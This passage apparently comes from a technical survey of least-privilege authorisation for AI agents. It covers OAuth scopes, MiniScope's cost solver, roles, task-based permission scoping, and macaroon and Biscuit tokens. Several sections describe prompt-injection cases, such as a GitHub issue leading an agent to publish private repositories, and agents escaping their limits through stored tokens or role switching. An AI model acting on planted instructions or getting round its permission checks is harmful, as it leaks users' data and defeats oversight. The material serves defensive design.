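Xu inferred the last column mainly from the type of web request each method uses, which may explain why the table lists any changes for a "read-only" permission. Based on these figures, a company that mainly fears leaks might choose the first permission because it reaches fewer services, while one that fears damage to its data would choose the second. Xu compared competing minimal grants on four measures: operations, changes, services and access to administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. The figures for the two main Microsoft modes were 23.4% and 15.7%.

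Even when the measures agree, minimality may be too weak a standard. Xu gave six current language models 285 Microsoft tasks, each with a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants, and asked them to choose the one with the least extra authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was smaller on at least one of the four measures and no larger on the others. A test for minimality alone would pass nearly all of those choices.

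Xu's results are more encouraging about agents that acquire permissions one step at a time. On 23,448 artificial sequences of Google methods, taking the narrowest permission at each step led to the same minimum as considering the whole sequence at once at least 98.8% of the time. Google's permissions nest neatly, however, and Xu didn't run the test on Microsoft's.

### Choosing a set by cost

A working system still has to choose one set of permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) describes a program that makes this choice for language-model agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits its plan as a list of tool calls. The program works out which permissions the plan requires, asks the user to approve any new ones, and then blocks calls outside the approved permissions. It holds the user's credentials itself, so the agent can't bypass the check by using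 them directly.

The permissions in question are OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that a service defines for outside applications. An obvious method would be to find the narrowest scope for each call and combine them. This fails when a call has several unrelated scopes that would authorise it, as 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar do. MiniScope instead treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each scope v gets a variable x_v, which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

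Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. If the user has already approved some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

The solver weights each scope by the number of methods it authorises and selects the sufficient set with the lowest total. Suppose the assistant must list events and read Ana's time zone. In this invented example, an events scope authorises 5 methods, a settings scope authorises 3, and a general read-only scope authorises 12, including all of these. The two narrow scopes authorise 8 in total, so the solver selects them over the general one.

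A plain sum can also give the wrong result because it double-counts methods that appear in two scopes. If the two narrow scopes had 5 methods each and shared 3 of them, they would authorise 7 methods, but their sum would be 10. A general scope containing those 7 methods and one more would count as only 8, so the solver would select it even though it authorises more. The published formula therefore doesn't guarantee a minimal grant in Xu's sense unless the cost function allows for overlap.

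Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had generated for ten real applications. For comparison, they gave five language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the set that granted the least privilege. The three proprietary models, all from 2025, matched MiniScope's solver on 70–83% of requests, and the two open ones on 20–34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors were sets that would work but granted more privilege than the solver's. The models did worst with services such as Google Calendar, where scopes nest several levels deep, and with requests that involved several applications.

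The test used the solver's answers as the standard, so no model could outscore the solver. Some of the models' "over-privileged" answers may have been other minimal sets that authorised more methods. The test is good evidence that the 2025 models were unreliable at minimising this measure, but it can't show that this was the right measure to minimise.

The comparison with real products depends less on that choice. Zhu and colleagues examined the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 and found six connectors that asked for more than their stated functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading, but it requested scopes that covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, which reading doesn't require, whatever weight one assigns to each method.

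MiniScope added at most a few per cent to the time a request took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Its limits are coarser than Ana's errand needs, because an approved scope covers every method in it with any arguments. A Slack scope for sending messages typically lets the agent write to anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues chose this level because users who must approve every detail may start approving everything without reading. MiniScope also starts from the agent's plan, so if Ana's assistant submitted only the agency plan, MiniScope would ask her for access to her mail.

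The assigned costs are a value judgement. A cost that counts methods treats reading one calendar entry as being as bad as deleting every file. Under that cost, `bigquery` is the smaller grant, with 286 methods to 565 for `cloud-platform.read-only`. If the cost counted only methods that make changes, the order would reverse, and the solver would be just as exact. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of costs to developers and users. Xu would go further and have the system show the competing grants to whoever approves the request, since that person is accountable for the risk. This seems right when there are two or three options that differ in ways a person can understand, but it also adds to the reading that leads people to approve without looking.

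Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro imagine redrawing the access matrix to account for risk. Each row's height would reflect how likely its holder is to be corrupted or confused, and each column's width would reflect how much damage access to that resource could do. The filled area would then roughly represent the system's exposure to attack. They don't draw the resized matrix because the knowledge needed to put numbers on it is largely inaccessible.

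### From least privilege to least autonomy

Measuring each delegate's permissions separately can miss what several delegates could do together. For organisations that run many agents, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes adding "least autonomy" to least privilege, which concerns what one agent can access. Least autonomy concerns what becomes possible when that agent's permissions combine with those of every agent it can influence.

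Suppose Ana's assistant is a program that can write to a shared sheet of planned trips. A finance agent reads the sheet and the company's ledger, and pays invoices. The assistant has no permission to pay anyone, but a false entry in the sheet might lead the finance agent to make a payment.

Parisel represents such connections as a graph. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies. The graph includes the arrow only if the potential influence reaches a threshold, θ, set by the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

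The measure of influence depends on how far apart resources are in the organisation. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. For a shared-resource connection, the influence is the largest such distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If only the company as a whole contains both the travel sheet and the ledger, and the sensitivity factor is 1.35, their distance is 1/2 × 1.35 = 0.675. If both are in the same department at depth 1, the distance is about 0.17 with the same factor. With θ at 0.5 and no other connection, the arrow appears in the first case but not in the second.

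The idea is close to Miller and Shapiro's least authority, which already included effects that a program causes through others. Parisel adds a way to calculate a warning from an organisation's own records before anything goes wrong. He presents the graph as a cautious screening tool, not as proof that one agent can command another. But the warning depends heavily on the threshold and the sensitivity factors, which people must choose, much as they choose MiniScope's costs. In the example, moving the ledger into the travel department removes the arrow, although a false entry in the sheet could still lead to the same payment. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file and overwriting it are at distance zero from each other. Despite its name, effective autonomy counts the actions within an agent's reach, not the decisions it makes without asking anyone.

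## Limits by object and by function: scopes and roles

Ana can narrow a grant by naming the objects it covers, such as her calendar or one hotel. She can also name a function, such as "travel assistant", that her company has given a set of permissions. On the web, limits on the objects a program can access usually take the form of OAuth scopes, while companies usually record functions as roles.

### What a scope can express

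Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data from another service often asked for the user's password, which gave it broad access to the account. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) describes an alternative, the access token. In its example, a printing service receives a token for a user's photos without learning the user's password for the photo site.

The scope of a token is a list of words separated by spaces, such as `calendar.read mail.send`. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, defines the words, and each word adds a range of access. The server may grant less than the application requested, but it must then report the granted scope to the application. When a token expires, the application can exchange a longer-lived "refresh token" for a new token with the same or narrower scope.

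These rules fit the definition of attenuation well. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a scope doesn't define Ana's own rights, which the service still has to check, so the assistant can do only what both the scope and her rights allow.

Scopes are less useful for keeping a grant minimal. The server defines the scope words in advance, so they can describe kinds of operation but rarely the details of one errand. A server could define the word `charge-up-to-600`, but it would need another word for every other amount, and more for every hotel. Each word only adds access, so an application can't request all of Ana's mail except the letters from her doctor unless the server has defined a word for that.

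### A token for forty tools

GitHub, a service where programmers store code, has a particularly wide scope called `repo`. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines it as full access to public and private repositories, which hold projects' files and their history. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, users can't currently give an application read-only access to source code.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* applies this to a coding assistant that reaches GitHub through the company's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user has signed in with a "classic" token that has the `repo` scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every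 repository the user can access.

The excess is dangerous because strangers can usually open issues in a public repository. In a reported attack that the paper cites, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

The user could limit the assistant by tool, by argument or by the data a tool returns. GitHub (2025) introduced a setting for loading individual tools. Until then, someone who needed only one tool for reading files and one for reading proposed changes had to load two whole groups, 27 tools in total. If the assistant in the example had only its two issue-reading tools, it couldn't publish anything through the server, but it could still read the issues of every private repository. A check on the arguments could prevent that by refusing any call that names a different repository.

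A limit on the data returned might let the assistant see each issue's title and status but not the comments. Less confidential detail could then leak, and a stranger would have less room to plant an instruction. But the summary might be worse, since people often settle an issue in the comments.

Where a limit takes effect also matters. Loading only two tools doesn't narrow the token, which the user may have stored in a file on the same computer. A coding assistant that can run commands there may be able to find the token and call GitHub directly, with all the rights of `repo`. The server now also hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, which GitHub (2026) describes as a way to reduce clutter and prevent errors. A token with wide scopes therefore still produces a long list of tools.

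A narrower token works regardless of which tools the assistant can see. GitHub offers "fine-grained" tokens, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that one restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Users who don't want to make a new token each time have a good reason to keep the classic one. Even careful users may end up with it, because GitHub's documentation for the server recommends "minimum scopes" and then lists `repo` as the scope for repository operations.

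### Naming one action on one resource

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, propose a more precise form of request, which is now an internet standard (RFC 9396). They consider scopes adequate for a request such as reading someone's profile, but inadequate for transferring €45 to a particular merchant. Under their standard, an application describes the permission it wants in an object with named fields. One of their examples is a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A at a stated bank account. For Ana's errand, a booking service might define an object like this:

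```json
{
  "type": "hotel_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "city": "Lyon",
  "rooms": 1,
  "maximum": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "600.00"}
}
```

The `type` determines which other fields the object may contain and what they mean. The standard suggests some common fields, including actions, locations and kinds of data, and each service defines the rest. In this example, the booking service would have to define and check `city` and `maximum` itself.

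An authorisation server must refuse an object that has an unknown type, contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. This protects Ana if the application misspells `maximum`, because a server that ignored the misspelled field would issue a token without a ceiling.

The fields can also grant more than they appear to, because each action listed in an object applies to each kind of data listed there. An application that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the kinds of data "contacts" and "photos" in one object is requesting all four combinations, including the right to change the contacts. If it only needs to read the contacts and change the photos, it must send two objects, one for each.

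An application doesn't always know in advance which resource it needs. In another of the standard's examples, an application requests access to account information without naming any accounts. The owner chooses the accounts on the consent screen, and the server adds them to the approved object, so she doesn't have to give the application access to all her accounts for it to find the right one.

This precision makes grants harder to compare. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore provide no standard way to decide whether one arbitrary request is narrower than another. Each service needs its own rules, much as Niyikiza's checker needs an explicit rule for every pair of limits it compares.

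Applications also need to know which fields a service accepts. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard defines no machine-readable description of the types, so developers must agree on them separately. His draft would let applications look up the descriptions as they run. Without something like this, an agent that finds a new hotel site mid-task may have no way to learn how to phrase a narrow request, even if the site would accept one.

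### Limits lost in translation

The authorisation server that approves Ana's limits may be separate from the service that takes the booking. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the authorisation server to make the approved details available to that service, for example in the token or in reply to a query. If a limit doesn't reach the service, the service can work correctly and still do something Ana ruled out.

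Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a user allows an agent to send a summary, S, to Alice. The system records the content and recipient in a structured policy but issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent tries to send S to Bob, the mail service verifies the credential and delivers the message. Checking the credential more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the limits on content and recipient.

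To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require every effect that the controls allow to be one that the approved policy permits. They write the condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α restates those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of everything the policy permits.

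In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "send S to Alice". With a credential to send any mail, E(M(P)) also contains the delivery of S to Bob, which α restates as "send S to Bob". That action isn't in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails, even if the agent never writes to Bob. To meet the condition, the system could put the recipient and content in the credential for the mail service to check, or have another program check them before the request reaches the service.

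The classic GitHub token also fails this test. If P permits only reading the issues of one repository, any token that can write, or that can read another repository, allows effects outside ⟦P⟧.

Like attenuation, the condition holds for controls that allow nothing. It takes P as given, so it can hold when the policy is wrong. If Ana meant a different Alice, the summary will go to the wrong person even if the controls enforce P perfectly.

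An error in α can make an unsafe system appear safe. For example, the policy refers to Alice, while the mail service handles an address. If that address belongs to a mailing list that includes Bob, α would be wrong to translate it as "Alice". Zhou and Zhang think that a program could check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must be in a language simple enough for the comparison to be decidable. When α can't determine exactly which resource a call will reach, it must include every resource the call might reach. The agent must also have no way to cause effects outside the monitored routes.

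Under one proposal, each tool comes with an "effect contract", which describes the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. The system may block legitimate work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and may miss a violation if the contract omits effects it can. Someone also has to keep the contract up to date. If a tool starts forwarding its input to an outside company, it has a new effect even if its name and arguments stay the same, and an old approval may no longer cover what it does.

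### Roles and sessions

The limits described so far each apply to a particular token or request. Listing the permitted objects for each person would be impractical in a company with thousands of employees, so such a company usually attaches permissions to job functions instead. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gave this practice its standard definition.

An administrator assigns permissions to roles and people to roles. A person can have several roles, and many people can share one. When someone starts work, she opens a *session* and activates some or all of her roles. For a session s that belongs to a user u,

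Active(s) ⊆ Roles(u)

Rights(s) = the union of Perm(r) for every role r in Active(s)

where Perm(r) is the set of permissions attached to role r. Permissions reach people only through roles. If Ana's assistant leaves, the company can give the "travel assistant" role to a successor without having to work out again which calendars and booking tools the job requires.

The rule for active roles also lets people work with less than their full rights. Suppose Ana has three roles, "employee", "card holder" and "trip approver". When she books a room, she activates only the first two. A program she starts in that session can charge her card but can't approve anyone's trip.

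*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) expresses this kind of self-restriction in a logic of requests. A principal A can make a request as A or as "A as R", meaning A acting in the role R, and an access list can name either. If the list for the company card names only Ana, a request from "Ana as guest" fails. If the list for a printer names "Ana as guest", Ana's ordinary requests also succeed, because in the logic A has at least the authority of "A as R". Taking on a role can therefore only reduce a principal's authority, so Ana might run an unfamiliar program as "Ana as guest", much as Saltzer and Schroeder's careful user logs in under another name for unrelated work.

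The protection disappears if the program can leave the role. When Ana restricts herself, she can drop the restriction whenever she likes, which is convenient and harmless. But a language-model agent that can switch from "Ana as guest" to Ana might do so because it followed an instruction on a web page. The surrounding software should therefore choose the agent's role and keep the agent in it.

### Separation of duty

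Some permissions are acceptable individually but dangerous together. Someone who can add hotels to the company's list of suppliers and also approve their invoices could invent a hotel and pay herself. *Separation of duty* is the rule that no one person should control both steps. The static form prevents an administrator from assigning both roles to the same person. The dynamic form lets a person have both roles but not activate them in the same session.

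Attenuation can't break such a rule, because removing permissions from a set never creates a forbidden pair. But if two delegates each have a harmless grant, a third delegate that receives both may have a combination the company wanted to prevent.

The dynamic form also assumes that giving up a role ends its influence, which is doubtful for a language-model agent because it may keep what it has read in its context after losing access to the source. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* therefore modifies the rule so that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing something outside. Once an agent has had access to sensitive data, the session counts as sensitive until the system discards the agent's context, even if the access ends earlier.

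### One agent for three employees

Combining grants is hard to avoid when several people share an agent. Suppose Ana's company sets up one agent for her and two colleagues, with a single fixed role:

| Employee | What the agent needs for that employee's tasks |
|---|---|
| Ana, who travels | read her calendar, charge her card |
| Ben, in personnel | read personnel files |
| Chloe, in sales | send mail to customers |

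The smallest role that works is the union of the three sets of permissions in the right-hand column, because leaving any permission out would make the agent fail at some employee's task. The agent has all of these permissions whichever employee it is working for. While it looks for Ana's hotel, it can also read personnel files and write to people outside the company. An instruction planted on a hotel's website could exploit both permissions, although Ana has neither.

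Each employee's grant can satisfy attenuation here, since Ana, Ben and Chloe each give the agent only rights they have. But no single employee has all the rights the agent receives. It can access both personnel files and outside mail, a combination the company may have deliberately withheld from any one employee. If Ana asks about a colleague's salary, the agent could also become a confused deputy by using Ben's permission to answer her.

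The company could reduce the problem by using sessions, with a role defined for each employee's work and software around the agent that activates only the role of whoever made the request. Ana's errand would then run without access to personnel files. The software would also have to start each session with an empty context, or information that the agent read for Ben could appear in its work for Ana. Even then, Ana's role would have to cover a year of errands, not just the current one.

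### Replacing the role with the task

Companies have accepted broad roles partly because changing an employee's permissions for each task would take too much administrative work. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so a program can predict the permissions each task needs as soon as someone assigns it.

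Noyan tested a system that grants a permission only if the permission passes three checks. It must first be within the "role ceiling", a fixed set of permissions for the user's department. A classifier must then predict from the task description that the task needs it. Finally, a set of rules removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs, unless the company's policy allows the department to combine them. For instance, one rule removes web requests from any agent that can also read uploaded files. The rules resemble separation of duty, though they apply to permissions instead of roles.

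The test used 600 requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and kept 100 for testing. The fifteen permissions included reading a database and sending mail outside the company. Each counted for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its risk, so an agent with all fifteen had 31 points of exposure.

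| What limits the agent | Average exposure left (points) | Exposure removed | Tasks that lack a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three checks | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling alone. This is the fairest comparison, since few companies that use roles would give every agent all fifteen permissions. The size of the gain depends on how broad the roles are. Noyan's roles covered whole departments, and the Engineering and Security roles each had 26 of the 31 points. A company with a separate role for each job would probably gain less.

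The measure of exposure also counts removing a permission that a task needs as an improvement. Noyan's figures imply that a system granting exactly what each task needed would have removed at most about 86%. The classifier therefore came close to the right total, but partly by giving some tasks too much and others too little. The role ceiling raised the classifier's score slightly, but only by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

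The missing permissions are the most serious practical problem. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and that at least 90% of grants, averaged across the fifteen permissions, should be needed by the tasks. He tried six settings of the confidence thresholds for granting a permission, and none met both standards. With the strictest setting, 94% of grants were needed, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission.

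Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that Noyan gave only six examples, granted too few permissions in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa at the same thresholds. But it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa. Noyan prefers RoBERTa for security because an attacker can't use a permission the agent never had. The choice is less obvious for someone whose agent would stop on about one task in five because it lacked a permission.

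The rules about dangerous pairs of permissions had no effect when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. In that test, the rules reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Every department's role included reading uploaded files, so the rule about uploads removed web requests even from tasks that involved no upload. Of the 57 tasks the rules blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair.

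Checking for forbidden combinations before work starts can block a task because of permissions it will never use, since a broad role may contain many of them. Noyan suggests waiting until an agent has used one permission in a forbidden pair and then blocking the other, which is closer to the dynamic form of separation of duty. He hasn't tested this version. In principle, it would avoid most of the blocked tasks, but the agent would hold both permissions until one was blocked, and an attacker who got around the monitor could use them together.

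None of the test requests came from an attacker, so the results show how many permissions the system withheld but not how many attacks it stopped. An instruction that the agent encounters on a website during the task can't change its permissions, because the classifier has already chosen them based on the task description. But if an attacker can alter the description itself, Noyan expects the classifier to grant whatever the altered task appears to need. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned each department's habits and might do worse in a new one.

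Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the permissions themselves. The permission to read a database covers everything from a public price list to customer records, and it accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. He recommends splitting it by data sensitivity before trying to improve the classifier. This would probably reduce the excess, which was concentrated in a few permissions. It is less likely to keep tasks from stopping halfway, because the missing permissions were spread almost evenly across twelve of the fifteen.

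## Conditional limits: time, amount, approval and history

The permissions in Noyan's test were coarse. One remedy is to split them, and another is to leave a permission whole but attach a *condition*, a requirement that must be met when the delegate uses it. Suppose Ana lets two assistants charge hotels to her card, but one of them only until Friday. A list of permissions without conditions would show the same entry for both, but on Saturday only one of them can charge a room to her card, so they have different authority.

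A grant with conditions is a set of pairs, each made up of a request r and a situation s in which the delegate makes it:

Allowed = {(r, s) : r ∈ Scope, and C₁(r, s), …, Cₙ(r, s) all hold}

Another condition can remove pairs from this set but can't add any, so it always attenuates the delegated authority. The situation can include the date, someone's approval or everything the delegate has done so far.

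### What the checker has to know

Conditions differ in how much the program that checks them needs to know:

| Condition on Ana's grant | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| at most €600, at a hotel in Lyon | the request |
| before Friday, from the office network | a clock and the sender's network address |
| only if the company's travel desk agrees | a statement from the travel desk that the checker can verify |
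| only once, or at most €600 in total | a record of earlier bookings |

The conditions in the first two rows are *stateless*, meaning that the checker can test them without remembering anything. Those in the last row are *stateful* because the result depends on past events. The travel desk's consent can be stateless if its statement is sent with the request, but consent to a single booking is stateful.

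Small differences in wording can move a condition from one row to another. "At most €600" limits each charge, so an assistant could comply while booking ten rooms at €600 each. "At most €600 in total" prevents this, but only if the checker has a record of the other bookings.

The checker also has to apply the test just before the software acts. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a message may still be in a queue when someone withdraws the approval for it. If Ana approves a booking on Monday and the software sends it on Thursday, a check on Monday won't reveal that she cancelled the trip on Wednesday.

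### How a macaroon carries its conditions

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token whose holder can add conditions, called "caveats", without contacting the service that issued it. The design relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but without it, it is infeasible to produce the right string for a new message or to recover the key from a string.

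Suppose a travel service can charge Ana's company card for hotels, trains and flights. It issues her a macaroon, which she narrows for the errand:

1. The service chooses a secret root key K and a random identifier, id. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id) and gives Ana id and s₀. This token covers everything she may do at the service.
2. Ana's software adds a caveat that allows only one tool, using s₀ as the key: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "tool = book_hotel").
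3. It adds the price limit: s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 600 EUR").
4. It adds the deadline: s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < Friday 00:00").

The assistant receives id, the text of the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. To book a room, it sends all of this with the request. The service uses id to look up K, recomputes the chain through the listed caveats and compares the result with s₃. It also tests each caveat against the request and its own clock. A caveat it can't confirm, perhaps because it can't parse the wording, counts as failed.

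To remove the deadline, the assistant would need s₂, the signature of the token without that caveat. It has only s₃, and it can't reverse the HMAC. If it deletes the text of the deadline but leaves s₃ in place, the service will compute s₂ and find that it doesn't match s₃. Changing 600 to 900 also changes every later signature.

Adding a caveat is easy because s₃ is also the key for the next step. The assistant can compute s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "hotel = A") and pass the narrower token to a colleague. It could add "amount ≤ 5000 EUR" in the same way, but this would not raise the limit, since the €600 caveat must still hold.

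All this protects Ana only if the assistant never gets the wider token. If her software leaves the original, with s₀, in a file that the assistant can read, the assistant can use that one instead. For the same reason, an agent that narrows its own token isn't limited by the narrower one unless it loses access to the original.

A macaroon is also a *bearer* token, so anyone who steals it can use it, in this case to book a hotel room for up to €600 before Friday. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that software add caveats just before sending a token, for example to limit its use to a few seconds and a single network address. This takes little enough computation to do for every request. On their 2.33 GHz test machine, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method.

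### Consent from someone else

The company may also want its travel desk to approve the trip. A macaroon can require this through a *third-party caveat*, even if the travel service has no existing connection to the travel desk.

Ana's software chooses a fresh key, c, and makes two encrypted copies of it. It encrypts one with s₃, which the travel service can recompute, so the service can open that copy. The travel desk can open the other, which also contains the question it must answer, such as "Is this trip approved?" The software puts both copies in the caveat and extends the chain of signatures over them as usual.

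The assistant sends the second copy to the travel desk. If the answer is yes, the desk returns a *discharge macaroon*, a token whose chain of signatures starts from c. The desk can add caveats to it, such as a ten-minute time limit. The travel service then recovers c from its own copy and uses it to verify the discharge. Without a valid discharge, the service refuses the booking.

Before sending the discharge, the assistant's software has to tie it to the main token, for example by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise, a fake travel site that tricked the assistant into sending a request could reuse the approval with another token containing the same caveat. López-Alt formally studied the security of such constructions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013). According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs showed that the copies must use authenticated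 encryption, which also detects tampering.

None of this ensures that the travel desk knows exactly what it is approving. If it approves "the Lyon trip", the assistant could use that approval to book a different hotel from the one the desk intended. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties a user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description.

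### Why "once" needs a shared record

Ana also wants the token to work only once. She can add "use once" as a caveat, and the assistant can't remove it, but the service can't check it from the token alone. Suppose the assistant sends the same request twice on Wednesday, a minute apart. Both requests have the same token and amount, and both arrive before Friday. A service that keeps no record of past requests has no basis for treating them differently, so it must accept both or refuse both. Marking the token as used wouldn't help, because the assistant can keep an unmarked copy.

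The travel service therefore has to keep a record of used tokens. If it records id, the first booking will also use up every other token that Ana has derived from her original. If it records the final signature, the assistant can add a harmless caveat to get a new signature and book again. It would be better for Ana's software to put a random serial number in the caveat, such as "single use, number 7F3A". Every token derived from hers will then contain that number. The service accepts a request only if the number isn't in its record, and adds the number as it accepts.

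The check and the update must happen as a single step. If two of the service's computers keep separate records, or if one of them checks the record and updates it a moment later, two simultaneous requests can both succeed. The same problem affects software that tracks an agent's history. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantees of one such system, Bounded Agents, depend on it deciding on requests one at a time.

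Ana could instead use a third-party caveat and have a separate counting service issue only one discharge. The travel service would still need its own record, because the assistant could use the same discharge twice before it expires.

If the booking succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, the assistant may try again and, without the record, book a second room. The record lets the service refuse the second attempt, but the assistant still has no confirmation that Ana has a room. If the service records the number and the card payment then fails, the assistant has used up its only attempt. The service can avoid both problems by recording the number and the booking together, and by returning the original confirmation when it receives the number again.

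The deadline keeps the record short, because the service can delete the number after Friday, when the time caveat blocks the token anyway. Short lifetimes also reduce the need for a record of withdrawn grants. If a token lasts a minute, Ana can end the grant by not renewing the token. Birgisson and colleagues list this among four ways to revoke a token; another is to check an outside list of revoked tokens.

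Enforcing a limit on total spending requires a running sum, which is harder to keep when several sub-delegates share the limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names "aggregation bounds", or limits on the total across many calls, as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### What Biscuit changes

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because the check requires the root key, which anyone could use to forge tokens. This suits a single travel service, but if Ana's company wanted one token to work at several independent services, it would have to trust each of them with the key.

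Biscuit, a newer format from the hosting company Clever Cloud that is now an Eclipse Foundation project, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to Biscuit's documentation, each block's signature also covers a public key for the next block. The token's holder has the matching private key and uses it to sign an added block. To replace Ana's block, the assistant would need the private key she signed it with, which she doesn't pass on.

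Birgisson and colleagues had outlined a public-key version themselves but thought it slow, since every delegation needs a new key pair. Creating an RSA pair took 54 milliseconds on their machine. Biscuit uses newer signature schemes whose keys are much faster to create.

Biscuit also has a standard language for conditions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) criticises macaroons because a caveat is basically a string of bytes, for which each developer has to invent an encoding and a way to test it. Biscuit's conditions use a version of Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and rules. Ana's could look like this:

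```
check if tool("book_hotel");
check if amount($a), $a <= 600;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-09T00:00:00Z;
```

The service supplies the facts about each request, such as `amount(580)`. A check succeeds if any fact available to it satisfies it, so an assistant booking a €900 suite could try to pass a spending limit by adding a block containing `amount(1)`. Biscuit prevents this by restricting the checks in a block to facts from the service, that block and earlier blocks.

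A limit of one use still requires a record of that use. The documentation lists revocation among Biscuit's "non goals" because revocation requires storage outside the token. But the source code on docs.rs includes a function that returns a unique identifier for each block, which makes the record easier to keep. A service could record the identifier of Ana's block after the first booking and then refuse every token that contains it.

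### Cheques, cards and powers of attorney

A company bank account that needs two signatures on each cheque has a consent condition. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, the company's signature is unauthorised if a required one is missing. The condition only works if someone checks the signatures, but banks process most cheques by machine, and many American banks' terms disclaim any duty to check for a second signature. The condition also fails if the second signatory signs a book of blank cheques before going on holiday, because that approval isn't tied to any amount or payee.

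Spending limits can be stateless or stateful. A shop can apply a limit on each purchase from the price alone, but a monthly limit requires the bank's running total. When shops accepted small card payments without contacting the bank, a cardholder could exceed the monthly limit through many small purchases, because no shop knew about purchases made at the others. Employees can avoid a limit on each purchase by splitting one order into two invoices. Purchasing rules often counter this by treating related orders as one, which requires someone to keep track of them.

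A *power of attorney* is a document that authorises someone to act for the principal, often in financial matters. A "springing" power takes effect only when a stated event occurs, usually the principal's loss of mental capacity. A bank clerk can't tell from the document whether that has happened. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model for American state laws, the principal can name someone to certify that it has. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist can usually do so. Like a discharge macaroon, the certificate is evidence that the condition has been met.

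It can also cause the same kind of delay. Bills may fall due while the family looks for a doctor willing to certify incapacity, or while the bank examines the certificate. Many lawyers therefore recommend a power that takes effect immediately, although the principal then loses the protection of the condition and must rely on the delegate's honesty.

### Limits on combinations

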